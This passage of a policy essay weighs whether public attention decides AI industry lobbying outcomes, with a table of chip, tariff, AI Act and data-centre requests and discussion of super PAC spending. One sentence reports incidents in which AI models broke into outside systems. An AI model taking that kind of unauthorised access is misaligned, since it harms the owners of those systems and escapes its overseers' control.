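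The theory also predicts that companies will keep winning on less visible questions. The table compares several requests from Europe and the United States. The attention column is a rough judgement.

| What businesses wanted | Public attention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A larger tax credit for chip factories, 2025 | Low | They got it |
| No GAIN AI Act in the defence bill, 2025 (Nvidia) | Low | Congress left it out |
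| No US tariff on chips for American data centres, 2026 | Low | They got an exemption |
| Machinery moved out of the EU AI Act's main rules, 2026 | Low | They got it |
| A ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Moderate | The Senate removed it |
| No new chip controls in the defence bill, 2026 (Nvidia) | High by December | Leaders agreed to include them |
| New data centres, 2026 | High | Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 measures |

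The pattern fits the theory, but the requests differ in other ways. For instance, data centres can raise their neighbours' bills, while taxpayers as a whole pay for chip subsidies. The defeat of the GAIN AI Act was a victory for one large company but a loss for Microsoft, which wanted the bill. The ban on state laws failed a year before the public backlash was strongest, which suggests that governors and state legislators could defeat the industry without much help from voters.

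An industry can also get its way when public opinion is strongly against it. More than 70 per cent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy in May 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*. Trump still ordered action against state AI laws that December. People can hold an opinion on AI without letting it decide their vote, so this is not quite a counterexample, but it does show that poll answers are a poor measure of salience.

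The effect of public attention is harder to separate from the effect of the events that caused it. Hashim and Irwin blame Leading the Future's failure mainly on the public reaction to the summer's incidents, in which AI models broke into outside systems. Those incidents made AI more prominent, but they also gave legislators new evidence of danger. Some legislators might have supported stricter laws because of that evidence, even if no voter had noticed the incidents.

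The super PACs probably also made AI a more visible issue for voters. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the industry's spending had this effect, and Bores said much the same about the campaign against him. A company that expects to win without public attention has good reason to avoid a $21 million fight in New York. Leading the Future's later behaviour is consistent with having learned this. Sledge reports that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and Sledge's sources thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. A shortage of new donations could also explain the caution, but the network still had more than $20 million after the election.
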